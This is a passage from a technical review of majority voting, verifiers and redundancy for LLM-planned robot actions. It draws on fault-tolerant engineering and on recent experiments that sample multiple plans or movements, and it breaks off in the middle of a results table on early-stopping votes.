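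How well a model can judge success depends on what the camera shows. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models on judging whether 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources had succeeded. The models were nearly always right when success showed in an object's movement. On assembly tasks that depend on parts touching properly, none exceeded a balanced accuracy of 60%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of accuracy on successful attempts and accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores 50%.

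Models built to detect failures give mixed results. The detector in *Guardian* (2025) recognised 91% of successful actions but only 76% of failed ones. If a robot completes 80% of its tasks and a detector has those rates for whole tasks, about 6% of the tasks it marks as successful have actually failed. That is much lower than the 20% error rate of an agent that always reports success, but the detector also rejects 9% of the successful tasks.

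*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a newer checker that can use extra cameras. The 268 test attempts came from a robot model that also appeared in the checker's training data. On robots and laboratories not in that data, the checker was noticeably worse at ranking successes above failures.

An agent that checks its own work from the same text and images it used for planning is likely to repeat its mistakes. Shaji and colleagues recommend an external check by a person or a separate model. A thermometer would be better than either for the soup, because it measures the temperature, which is what the person wants to know.

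### What engineers learned from redundant machines

Engineers faced similar problems long before language models. In *triple modular redundancy*, three identical units do the same job and a voting circuit passes on the majority's output. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed the method, which they trace to the mathematician John von Neumann. If each unit works with probability *R* and the units fail independently, the trio works with probability

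$$3R^2 - 2R^3$$

This is Condorcet's formula for three voters, so triplication makes things worse when *R* is below one half.

Lyons and Vanderkulk found that reliability depends on where the votes take place. If a computer has a 37% chance of completing a mission without a failure, running three complete copies and voting at the end lowers that chance to 31%. Dividing the computer into 60 equally reliable modules, running three copies of each, and voting after each module raises it to 95%, if the voting circuits never fail. For the same reason, voting on single steps works better than voting on whole plans.

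Real voting circuits can fail, and each extra module adds more of them. If the voting circuitry for each module works with probability 0.999, reliability peaks at about 98.8% with 1,000 modules and declines as more are added. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore triplicated the voting circuits too. A panel of three language-model planners has much less redundancy, because the planners usually share one vote counter, one camera and one gripper.

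Identical units protect against parts that wear out at random, but not against a flaw in their common design. Software engineers hoped to protect against design flaws by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

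The programs were very reliable. In a million test cases, six programs never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed in the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two. Knight and Leveson attribute such faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification. They conclude only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

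*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs, using five coding tools, various base models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and it appeared in programs from different companies' models.

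Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. More than half of all the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which a majority easily outvotes. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. The rest failed 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times, so nearly all of them must have failed on much the same cases. Voting removed faults that only one program had, but almost none of the shared ones.

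More testing can't always settle whether separate versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require. A kitchen robot doesn't need to meet that standard, so its designer can learn much more from tests.

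### When the vote counter fails

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply this kind of analysis to language models. Let Φ be the probability that at least two of three agents fail, and $\theta_V$ the probability that the vote counter fails. The system then fails with probability

$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi$$

For three independent agents with a competence of 0.8, the probability Φ that the majority is wrong is 0.104. If the vote counter also fails 5% of the time, the system fails 14.9% of the time, which cancels almost half of the improvement over a single agent. Adding agents can reduce Φ, but the system will still fail at least 5% of the time.

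A robot's vote counter may be a short program that almost never crashes, but it can also fail by counting equivalent plans as different, as with the ten soup plans, or by discarding a good plan because of its format. These failures are probably much more common than crashes.

The agents may also fail together. Tunctürk and colleagues describe this with a *common-cause fraction* γ, the share of the strongest agent's failures that come from a cause affecting all three agents. At γ = 0 the agents fail independently, and at γ = 1 the vote can't be more reliable than the strongest agent.

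They tested the method on chemical data, not on a robot. Three models read saved images of web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. A hazard statement counted if a majority of the models reported it. On the two substances with a single statement, no model made a mistake. The table gives the failures on the other seven, along with the estimated failure rate if 80% of requests were for substances of that kind:

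| System | Failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its actual results | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote was much more reliable than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. Someone who already knew which model was best would have gained no clear benefit from adding the others. With a vote counter that failed 5% of the time, the vote's calculated failure rate rose to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as Gemini's.

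Raising the common-cause fraction from 0 to 1 increased the upper end of the calculated range by only about one percentage point. But the fraction applies to the failures of the strongest model, GPT-5-mini, which had none in the tests. The formula also leaves out mistakes that only the two weaker models share, although two matching mistakes are enough to lose the vote. The small increase therefore doesn't justify ignoring common causes in a panel of equally good agents.

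The vote failed only once, when a server error prevented Gemini from answering and the software then required the two remaining models to agree. One of them omitted a hazard statement, so the vote omitted it too. A robot that goes ahead with two agents when the third takes too long would have the same weakness.

Nine substances are a very small sample. All of Gemini's failures involved one substance, and Qwen's involved three. The ranges in the table count every repeated reading as new evidence and reflect uncertainty about prior assumptions, not sampling error. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of readings, the estimated failure rate was 0.4–33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7% for the vote. These ranges are too wide to show whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is more reliable. All three models also read the same saved images, so the experiment didn't test what happens when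 the shared input is wrong.

### What a second camera would change

A second camera addresses the problem of shared input. Suppose the detection program mistakes 10% of metal bowls for plastic ones with each camera. If the errors are independent, both readings are wrong for 1% of metal bowls, and they disagree for 18%. When they disagree, the robot can't determine which reading is right, but it knows to look again or ask. With a third camera, it could use the majority reading.

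The warning is useful only if the robot can do something safe in response. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed. The soup robot can leave the microwave off. The agents also need to see both readings, because they can't see the disagreement if a program merges the readings into one line of text.

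Duplicated sensors can share a cause of failure, just as agents can. If half of each camera's errors come from a cause that affects both cameras, such as glare or paint on the bowl, both readings are wrong for 5.3% of metal bowls, instead of the 1% expected if the errors were independent. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. Faulty maintenance had let water into several of the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow, and the water froze in flight. A different kind of sensor, such as a metal detector in the gripper, is less likely to fail for the same reason as a camera.

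Even giving a model the same scene in two forms can help. Chakraborty and colleagues tested three small vision-language models, which included a nonexistent object in 32% to 47% of cases when given only an image, 30% to 41% when given only a text description, and 24% to 36% when given both. Using both consistently reduced these errors, but many remained.

A camera that shows the bowl on the floor can prompt the robot to try again, but more cameras would not make an impossible instruction possible, fix the vote counter or strengthen the robot's grip.

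## What happens to robot success when more plans or actions are sampled?

In published experiments, robots have usually succeeded more often when their software sampled more plans or actions, but the gains are much smaller than independent candidates could produce. Most of these systems select one candidate or average several instead of counting votes, so they provide only indirect evidence about majority voting.

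### Six planners for one car battery

*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the soup robot's panel. The Birmingham team used several runs of one model to plan how two robot arms should take apart an electric-car battery.

A camera and a detection program located the screws, cables and other parts. Software turned the result into text, for example listing a battery cell with four screws on top. An operator typed what to remove, and the model listed the parts in the order the arms should remove them, including any that had to come off first. A plan counted as correct only if the whole list matched an acceptable order.

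Every agent ran on Qwen3-32B with the same prompt and scene text, and only the random seed differed. Another run of the same model then acted as the verifier. It was told to return the first plan that met every rule on format, removal order and presence in the scene, or nothing if no plan did. There was therefore no vote, and five identical plans counted for no more than one. In the fullest version of the system, a short program also deleted any part whose name and coordinates did not appear in the scene text.

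Erdogan and colleagues collected 600 requests for 200 real scenes and ran each request three times under five set-ups, for 9,000 runs in total:

| Set-up | Whole plan correct | First step correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.1% | 86.6% | 5.6 s |
| Three agents and verifier | 78.7% | 86.3% | 21.9 s |
| Three agents, verifier and program check | 79.6% | 87.1% | 22.2 s |
| Six agents and verifier | 81.6% | 88.8% | 32.5 s |
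| Six agents, verifier and program check | 82.4% | 89.4% | 32.7 s |

The full system with six agents eliminated about a quarter of the single agent's faulty plans and took almost six times as long. The program check contributed 0.8 points of that improvement and added about 0.2 seconds.

With three agents and no program check, the first step was correct slightly less often than with one agent, although the paper lists this change among its significant gains. Its statistical tests also treat the three runs of each request as independent, which probably makes all the differences look more certain than they are.

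These figures measure correct plans, not completed tasks. The arms ran only in a small pilot, in which seven volunteers each made one request per arm. The six-agent system planned all 14 requests as the volunteers intended, but the pilot didn't test a one-agent system for comparison.

### How far is that from independent agents?

If three agents were each right with probability 0.761 on every request, independently of one another, at least two would be right with probability 3(0.761)² − 2(0.761)³ = 0.856, and at least one with probability 1 − 0.239³ = 0.986. The real system with three agents and a verifier reached 0.787.

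Neither number is a fair target. The first is for a majority vote, which Erdogan and colleagues did not use. It also assumes that correct plans always match, but the parts of some batteries can be removed in more than one order. The second assumes a verifier that never makes a mistake.

The shortfall could come from shared errors or from the verifier, and the published figures fit either explanation. If the verifier is perfect, the system fails only when every plan is wrong, so all three agents must have been wrong on 21.3% of requests, compared with 1.4% if their errors were independent. When one agent failed, the other two would also have failed almost nine times in ten.

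Now suppose that the plans are independent and the verifier is poor. Let *a* be the probability that it approves a correct plan and *b* the probability that it approves a faulty one. It rejects a plan with probability *c* = 1 − *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*, and the first plan it approves out of *n* is correct with probability

$$pa\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots + c^{\,n-1})$$

If *a* is 0.72 and *b* is 0.51, this gives 78.9% for three agents and 81.7% for six, almost exactly what Erdogan and colleagues observed. With such a verifier, the system's accuracy could never exceed 81.8%, however many plans were sampled. A verifier that approved every plan would always return the first one, so the system would be no more accurate than a single agent.

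Both causes probably contributed. The verifier uses the same model and reads the same text as the planners, so it may well miss their usual mistakes. Some requests are presumably also harder on every run, such as removing all the parts in the right order rather than just one cable.

Sampling can also repeat the same faulty plan. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied votes on workflows, which are plans for using software tools. With Qwen3.5-9B, wrong workflows that had outvoted a correct one won again in 24 of 25 cases in a second run. With GPT-4o-mini, the best correct workflow came within two votes of the winner in only one of 18 such cases, so a few more votes would rarely have changed the result.

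Erdogan and colleagues could separate the two causes by reporting how often at least one of the plans was correct. They could also test one agent with the verifier, which their experiment did not include, to see how much of the gain came from the extra plans.

### A committee of predicted movements

Other experiments sample movements instead of written plans. A vision-language-action model typically describes a movement with seven numbers: three for how far the gripper shifts, three for how it turns and one for whether it opens or closes. Two samples are rarely identical, so software can't simply count matching answers.

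*Vision-Language-Action Model Optimization for Real-Time Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Taherin and colleagues, 2025) describes VOTE, a system that chooses each robot movement by a vote among predictions. VOTE predicts the next eight movements each time it receives a camera image, so it has up to eight predictions for the current movement, one from the latest image and the others from earlier ones. It puts the predictions that point in roughly the same direction as the latest one in one group and the rest in another. The robot then carries out the average of the larger group. In a tie, it uses the average of the group without the latest prediction.

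Averaging only the largest group of similar predictions can prevent errors caused by averaging them all. If five predictions steer the gripper to the left of a jar and three steer it to the right, the average of all eight may run it into the jar, while the average of the five still takes it to the left.

Lin and colleagues tested this only in simulation, in three settings with two robots:

| Method | Average success |
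|---|---|
| Latest prediction only | 47.1% |
| Average of all predictions | 61.6% |
| Average of the larger group | 64.5% |

Most of the improvement came from using the earlier predictions at all, and the vote added 2.9 points. The gain from voting differed between settings. In the setting that varied the scene's appearance, the success rate was about the same with the vote (60.2%) as with plain averaging (59.6%). The largest gain, from 53.2% to 58.3%, amounts to about five more successes in 96 trials.

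This is the clearest case of vote counting among the movement experiments, but all the predictions come from one model, not separate agents. Each prediction uses slightly different evidence because the camera image changes as the robot moves, unlike five runs on the same line of text. However, the older predictions may be out of date.

### Letting a verifier choose the movement

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote only to decide whether the gripper should be open or closed. The system samples a few movements from OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, and takes the most common gripper setting. It then generates up to 16 variations on the sampled shifts and turns, and a trained verifier selects the one with the highest score.

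In simulation, RoboMonkey succeeded 47.5% of the time, about nine percentage points more than OpenVLA alone. On a real arm, it completed 24 of 40 attempts at unfamiliar tasks, compared with 14 for OpenVLA. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show what the gripper vote contributed.

Sampling more actions helps only if the verifier is good. With V-GPS, an earlier verifier, the robot completed only 12 of the 40 real-world attempts, fewer than with OpenVLA and no verifier. RoboMonkey's verifier learned from synthetic comparisons between better and worse movements, and the system's success rate in simulation rose from 37.5% to 46.3% as the number of comparisons grew.

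Having at least one good candidate among many means little, because random guessing can also produce one. Kwok and colleagues generated movements at random and always picked the one closest to what a human demonstrator had done. With more than 100 random movements to choose from, this beat OpenVLA's own choice. A robot can't use this method, because the right movement isn't known in advance.

*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoVer, a later system from partly the same team. CoVer also varies the wording of the instruction. Before the robot starts, a model rewrites the instruction in eight ways. The robot's model then proposes five movements for each version. A verifier scores all 40 movements, picks the wording with the highest average score and selects the best movement for that wording.

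Rewording instructions without selecting among the versions did not reliably improve success. In simulated tests with deliberately awkward instructions, using one random rewording changed success from 41.5% to 42.3% on familiar tasks and from 29.7% to 28.7% on unfamiliar ones. With random rewording, the robot put an eggplant in a basket 78% of the time but a can of Red Bull on a plate only 1% of the time. Adding the verifier and the full set of candidates raised success over the original model by 16 points on familiar tasks and by 31 on unfamiliar ones.

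On a real robot arm, CoVer raised the success rate by 30 percentage points on one task and 60 on another. On a harder simulated benchmark with a stronger base model, it raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.1%.

### Choosing by the model's own confidence

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, present MG-Select, a method that needs no separate verifier. It samples several movements and selects the one the model appears most confident about. It measures confidence by comparing the model's probabilities with those the model gives when the instruction or the arm's position is hidden. A movement scores highly if hiding that information changes the probabilities a lot.

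No votes are counted here either. In 24 simulated household tasks, the success rate did not rise steadily with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.1% | 46.9% | 46.1% | 46.6% | 48.4% |

Sampling 64 candidates instead of four gained 0.3 points. Jang and colleagues explain that a model trained on a particular task often memorises the demonstrations, so its samples converge on the same movement.

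On a real robot arm, MG-Select completed 23 of 32 attempts with unfamiliar objects, compared with 17 for the original model. On familiar tasks, it completed 46 of 96 attempts, compared with 36, but for these tasks its model had also received extra training to cope with hidden information. In simulation, that training alone raised success on pick-and-place tasks from 17.0% to 28.5%, and selecting among four candidates raised it further to 31.0%. Some of the real-world gain on familiar tasks may therefore come from the training.

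### Eight different plans beat eight samples

If samples from one model are too alike, a designer can try to make them differ usefully. *PlanDiv* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose several approaches to a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The model represents each approach as a list of numbers rather than a written plan, then turns it into a short series of movements. The robot carries out the series to which the model assigns the highest probability, without any voting.

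Suppose one approach succeeds with probability *q* in a given situation. If all *K* candidates follow it and their remaining errors are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. When a jar blocks the left side, *q* is zero for going left, so eight candidates that all go left will all fail. If one of them goes right instead and that route works 90% of the time, the set contains a successful movement 90% of the time.

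Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 simulated chains of five tasks, counting a chain as a success only if the robot completed all five:

| Source of the candidates | One candidate | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| PlanDiv, different approaches | 56.9% | 69.9% |
| PlanDiv, same approach resampled | 56.9% | 64.4% |
| Similar model without approaches | 56.1% | 64.9% |
| OpenVLA with the same training recipe | 54.8% | 63.9% |

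The first two rows are the most informative because they use the same trained model, first candidate and random numbers. Varying the approach added 5.5 points to the result from eight samples of one approach. Four different approaches reached 65.1%, slightly better than eight samples from any other source.

On a real arm, PlanDiv completed 51 of 54 attempts at two tasks with more than one solution, while a different model that produces a single output completed 40. On a task with one solution, they completed 25 and 24 of 25 attempts. These real-robot results are consistent with the idea that varied approaches help when a task has several solutions, but they can't show how much the extra candidates contributed because the comparison changed both the model and the number of candidates.

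### How often do all the candidates fail?

No published robot study appears to have both varied the number of LLM planners and measured the correlation between their errors. Earlier plan-voting systems such as SELP and Vote-Tree-Planner did not do both. Two studies of robot movements in simulation come close, because they report how often at least one candidate succeeded, which also gives the all-wrong rate, or how often every candidate failed.

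One is PlanDiv. In the other, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested a *world action model*, which proposes movements together with predicted images of their results. They ran it 16 times in each of 720 simulated household scenes, changing only the random seed. The table shows how often every candidate failed:

| Candidates | PlanDiv, same approach | PlanDiv, different approaches | Yuan and colleagues, complete runs |
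|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 23.8% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 19.8% | 16.6% | 31.7% |
| 4 | 16.8% | 11.2% | 28.6% |
| 8 | 13.9% | 7.9% | 25.3% |
| 16 | – | – | 22.6% |

If failures were independent, two PlanDiv candidates would both fail in 5.7% of situations and two complete runs would both fail in 12.7% of scenes, but the actual rates are far higher. If the second candidate is about as good as the first, the error correlation is roughly 0.8 for complete runs and for resampled movements, and 0.6 for different approaches. Researchers measured a correlation close to 0.8 between runs of one language model on text tasks, although the models and tasks were different.

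With an error correlation of 0.8, 16 runs are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. Voting would therefore add little to a single run, even if software could decide which movements counted as the same answer.

Yuan and colleagues also tested single decisions by returning the simulator to 48 recorded moments, trying 16 candidate movements from each and letting the same model finish the task. All 16 candidates led to success at 32 moments, and all 16 led to failure at ten. The choice mattered only at the other six, where fewer than one candidate in five succeeded. A majority vote between the two outcomes would usually choose failure there, so only a selector that recognises the rare good movement could help.

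When the best of 17 scoring rules chose among four candidates at each decision, the robot completed 66.8% of tasks, compared with 65.9% with a single candidate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some rules hardly distinguished between the candidates. One used a vision-language model to rate progress and gave all four the same score in 79% of decisions.

PlanDiv's selector did better. With four different approaches, the first candidate succeeded in 76.2% of situations, the model's top-rated candidate succeeded in 83.2%, and at least one candidate succeeded in 88.8%. Selection therefore achieved more than half of the possible gain. One likely reason is that PlanDiv's candidates differ in ways that affect the outcome. *DiVeR* (2026) points out that sampled movements remain similar at routine moments, so the choice among them matters little.

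### What the extra candidates cost in time

The delay for a plan comes once, before the robot starts, while the delay for a movement comes again and again. The measured times are from different hardware, so they are comparable only within a row:

| System | One candidate | Several candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Battery planner | 5.6 s | 21.9 s for 3, 32.5 s for 6 |
| RoboMonkey | – | 0.65 s for 16 |
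| CoVer | 0.06 s | 0.15 s for 4, 0.45 s for 16, 0.87 s for 32 |
| PlanDiv | 0.12 s | 0.19 s for 4, 0.29 s for 8 |

For the battery, half a minute of planning is probably acceptable. Volunteers took 198 seconds on average to get from capturing the scene to an approved plan, while an expert who entered the coordinates of three parts by hand took about 300 seconds. The comparison is rough because the volunteers and the expert did different tasks.

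Even a delay of less than a second can be too long when a robot is choosing movements. A robot that makes 30 small movements per second and plans eight at a time needs a new set every 0.27 seconds. In simulation, PlanDiv usually met that limit with four candidates but not with eight. CoVer's main experiments used 40 candidates, which would take about 1.1 seconds if the time it needs keeps rising at the same rate with each added candidate.

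VOTE needs no extra samples, but it works only if the robot runs the model again before carrying out all the previously predicted movements. On a small onboard computer, each prediction takes 0.35 seconds. Lin and colleagues report a speed of 46 movements per second on that computer, but this applies when the robot carries out all 16 predicted movements before running the model again. At that setting no predictions overlap, so there is nothing to vote on.

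Training can keep some of the benefit without the repeated delay. In *Verify, Act, Distill*, Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026) used a verifier to score eight candidate movements, and the robot carried out their average, weighted toward the higher scores. Across 40 simulated tasks, this raised success from 54.1% to 76.4%. They then trained the model on the averaged movements from its successful attempts, using ten attempts per task. The trained model succeeded 70.6% of the time with a single candidate and no verifier. The starting model was deliberately undertrained, and a model that started at 83.2% improved only to 86.2%.

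## How should agents be chosen, their votes counted and the gain tested?

Every extra agent uses computing time, so each one should correct mistakes that the others make. Turkmen and colleagues prove that when agents err independently and are each right more than half the time, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate ones. A less accurate agent is worth choosing over a more accurate one only if it errs on different tasks from the rest of the panel.

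### Which differences between agents help?

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared panels of two to 16 agents on seven question benchmarks. The agents ran on three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They differed in base model, in persona (a line in the prompt such as "You are a careful logician"), in both or in neither. The table gives the results for a plain vote:

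| What differs | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.5% |
| Persona | 8 | 66.0% |
| Base model | 4 | 71.5% |
| Both | 2 | 76.9% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because two agents can't outvote each other. If a coin toss breaks ties, a vote of two is exactly as accurate as its members are on average, however their errors are correlated. So the pair must have had better members than the identical panels, or a helpful tie-breaking rule. Another comparison in the paper suggests better members, because a single agent scored 50.8% on GSM8K and a pair with one shared persona scored 86.5%. The figures for identical agents are also averages over the three models, so a mixed panel could beat them and still score below the best model.

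Tests with larger panels give better evidence. When Yang and colleagues gave eight agents built on a mix of base models different personas instead of the same one, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.6%. Different personas hardly helped when all the agents used the same base model.

The paper also measures diversity without an answer key. A program turns each agent's full response into a list of numbers and computes how similar each pair of lists is, from 0 for unrelated responses to 1 for equivalent ones. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, scaled to add up to 1, the effective number of different responses is

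$$K^* = 2^{-\sum_j \lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j}$$

Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.22 responses. On ARC, a set of science questions, using personas raised this count from 1.20 to 1.35 but improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. Using different base models raised the count only to 1.25 but improved accuracy by 2.5 points. Agents can evidently word their reasoning differently and still make the same mistakes, so a designer who has an answer key should compare the agents' errors directly.

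On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues measured latent correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the correlation among Kohli's nine judges. None of these experiments gave the agents different sensors, so the case for a second camera rests on reasoning about how errors arise rather than on measurement. That reasoning is strong where every agent reads the same faulty text.

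### Choosing agents by what they add

Turkmen and colleagues choose agents by *mutual information*, which measures how much a set of answers reduces uncertainty about the right one. Let *Y* be the right answer, $X_j$ the answer of a candidate agent and $E_j$ a variable that records whether that answer is wrong. $X_S$ and $E_S$ are the same things for the agents already on the panel. If errors don't depend on which answer is correct, adding the candidate contributes

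$$I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S)$$

The first term rewards an agent for being informative on its own, and the second penalises it for repeating the panel's answers. The last term rewards errors that form a pattern with the panel's errors, because the pattern can help reveal the right answer, as with the lone dissenter who was right whenever two agents agreed on a mistake.

The method starts with the most informative agent, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes most. On MMLU questions, it chose GPT-4.1 (85.0% accurate), then Qwen3-235B (82.2%) and Kimi K2 (82.1%), each from a different company. Selecting for difference alone can fill a panel with weak agents: a version without the last term chose GPT-4.1-nano third, although it was only 69.2% accurate.

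With five agents, the full method had an error rate of 16.3% on the medical questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for GPT-5-chat alone. On MMLU, six agents chosen by the method were wrong 14.1% of the time, and GPT-4.1 alone was wrong about 15.0% of the time. Careful selection lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point compared with the best single model, and it required five or six times as many calls.

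### Giving better agents more weight

Once the agents have answered, the software can give some votes more weight than others. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand and the agents err independently. An agent with competence *p* votes yes with probability *p* if yes is right and 1 − *p* if no is right. Its yes therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by *p*/(1 − *p*), and its no divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

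$$\log(\text{odds of yes}) = \sum_{\text{yes votes}} w_i - \sum_{\text{no votes}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The robot should follow the side with the larger total weight. A vote's weight is 2.20 for an agent with a competence of 0.9, 1.39 for 0.8, 0.41 for 0.6 and zero for 0.5. If competence is below one half, the weight is negative, so the vote counts against the agent's answer.

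A plain majority of one agent at 0.9 and two at 0.6 was right only 79.2% of the time, because the weaker agents could overrule the best one. Their combined weight of 0.81 is less than the best agent's, so they can't overrule it in a weighted vote. The panel is then right 90% of the time, which is no better than asking the best agent alone. Overruling that agent would take six agents at 0.6, all agreeing, or two at 0.8, whose combined weight is 2.77. With two agents at 0.8, the weighted vote therefore gives the same result as a plain majority, and both are right 92.8% of the time.

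In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that no other rule is more accurate when the agents are independent. For *K* options with equally likely wrong answers, the weight becomes log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)), so with three bowls, an agent that picks the safe one 40% of the time has a positive weight. A weighted vote is more accurate than any single agent unless one agent's weight is at least the sum of all the others'. Agents of equal accuracy get equal weights, so weighting doesn't change the result of a vote among repeated runs of one model.

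### Estimating the weights without an answer key

The weights depend on each agent's competence, which a designer may not know. Independent agents reveal it through how often they agree. If agents *i* and *j* agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of yes-or-no questions, then $2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$. Three agents give three such equations, and solving them for the first agent yields

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

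If the first agent agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 58%, and the second and third agree with each other on 56%, the first agent's competence is 0.9, assuming it is better than chance.

Ai and colleagues estimate weights for larger panels by a similar method. With four models from different developers, the weighted vote was right on 73.7% of preference judgments, the plain vote on 72.2% and the best model on 73.1%. In predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health phone programme, the weighted vote scored 85.8%, the plain vote 85.2% and the best model 85.3%. On MMLU the weighted vote scored 90.4%, above the plain vote's 89.3% but below the best model's 91.0%, though someone without an answer key might not know which model was best.

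Shared mistakes undermine this method because they raise agreement, which makes agents appear more accurate than they are. Three agents that are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors have the 0.39 correlation that Kohli measured, agree as often as independent agents that are right 89% of the time. Ai and colleagues extend their proofs to questions of varying difficulty, but their model assumes that every agent does at least as well as guessing on every question. That assumption fails for the gold-rimmed bowls, which agents usually get wrong.

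### Counting correlated votes

Agents that repeat one another should get lower weights because their votes are correlated. In the earlier example of five agents with a competence of 0.7, two agents copied another, and the panel was right only 70% of the time. If each of those three gets one-third of a vote, the panel works like three independent agents and is right 78.4% of the time.

Few real cases are this simple. A more general rule picks the answer that was usually right when the same pattern of votes occurred before. Three agents voting yes or no can produce only eight patterns, but 13 can produce 8,192. Turkmen and colleagues learned the rule for MMLU from 8,000 questions, so many patterns were rare or missing. The error rate rose from 14.1% with six agents to about 17.1% with all 13. Even with good estimates, the gain may be small. Kohli found that better vote counting closed little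 of the gap between the nine judges and independent ones.

### Letting the panel or an agent abstain

The software can also decline to answer when too few agents agree. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with repeated runs of one model. Requiring more votes can never increase the share of all questions that the panel answers correctly, but it can make the answers the panel does give more reliable.

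In one test, Llama3-8B read 500 reports from heart operations and extracted how badly the mitral valve leaked. A single run was right 70% of the time, and the most common answer across runs was right 74% of the time. With a strict threshold, 93% of the answers the panel gave were right, but some reports got no answer. On multiplication problems without written reasoning, a larger Llama model's accuracy rose from 61% to 88% in the same way.

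The paper's framework describes a question by its *bewilderment*, the chance that an agent gives a scattered wrong answer, and its *deceptiveness*, the chance that an agent gives one particular wrong answer when it doesn't give a scattered one. A threshold catches scattered mistakes because they rarely reach it, but the particular wrong answer to a deceptive question can reach it easily. If five runs are each right about a gold-rimmed bowl 20% of the time, all five give the wrong answer for 33% of such bowls and the right one for 0.03%.

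Individual agents can abstain too. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a jury theorem for agents that learn how competent they are from practice tasks and vote only if they are confident enough. For example, an agent that starts with no opinion about its competence, then gets three tasks right and two wrong, should be 66% confident that it is better than a coin toss.

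In Karge's simulations, half the agents had a competence of 0.75 and half 0.35. After 19 practice tasks with a confidence threshold of 50%, about 99% of the better agents and 9% of the worse ones would vote. Panels with this filter did better than panels in which everyone voted, unless the threshold was so strict that good agents abstained too. The theory assumes independent agents, and Karge leaves tests with LLMs to future work. Confidence is also measured for a typical task, so an agent that is right about most bowls would still vote confidently on gold-rimmed ones, even if it is wrong about them.

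### Stopping the vote early

Software doesn't have to wait for votes that can't change the result. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, stop as soon as the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more votes than there are agents left to ask. With nine agents, the system first asks five at once and stops if all five agree. It asks the agents that have most often matched earlier majorities first. The table shows averages over five benchmarks:

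| Method | Accuracy | Calls | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, one run | 84.8% | 1 | 468 |
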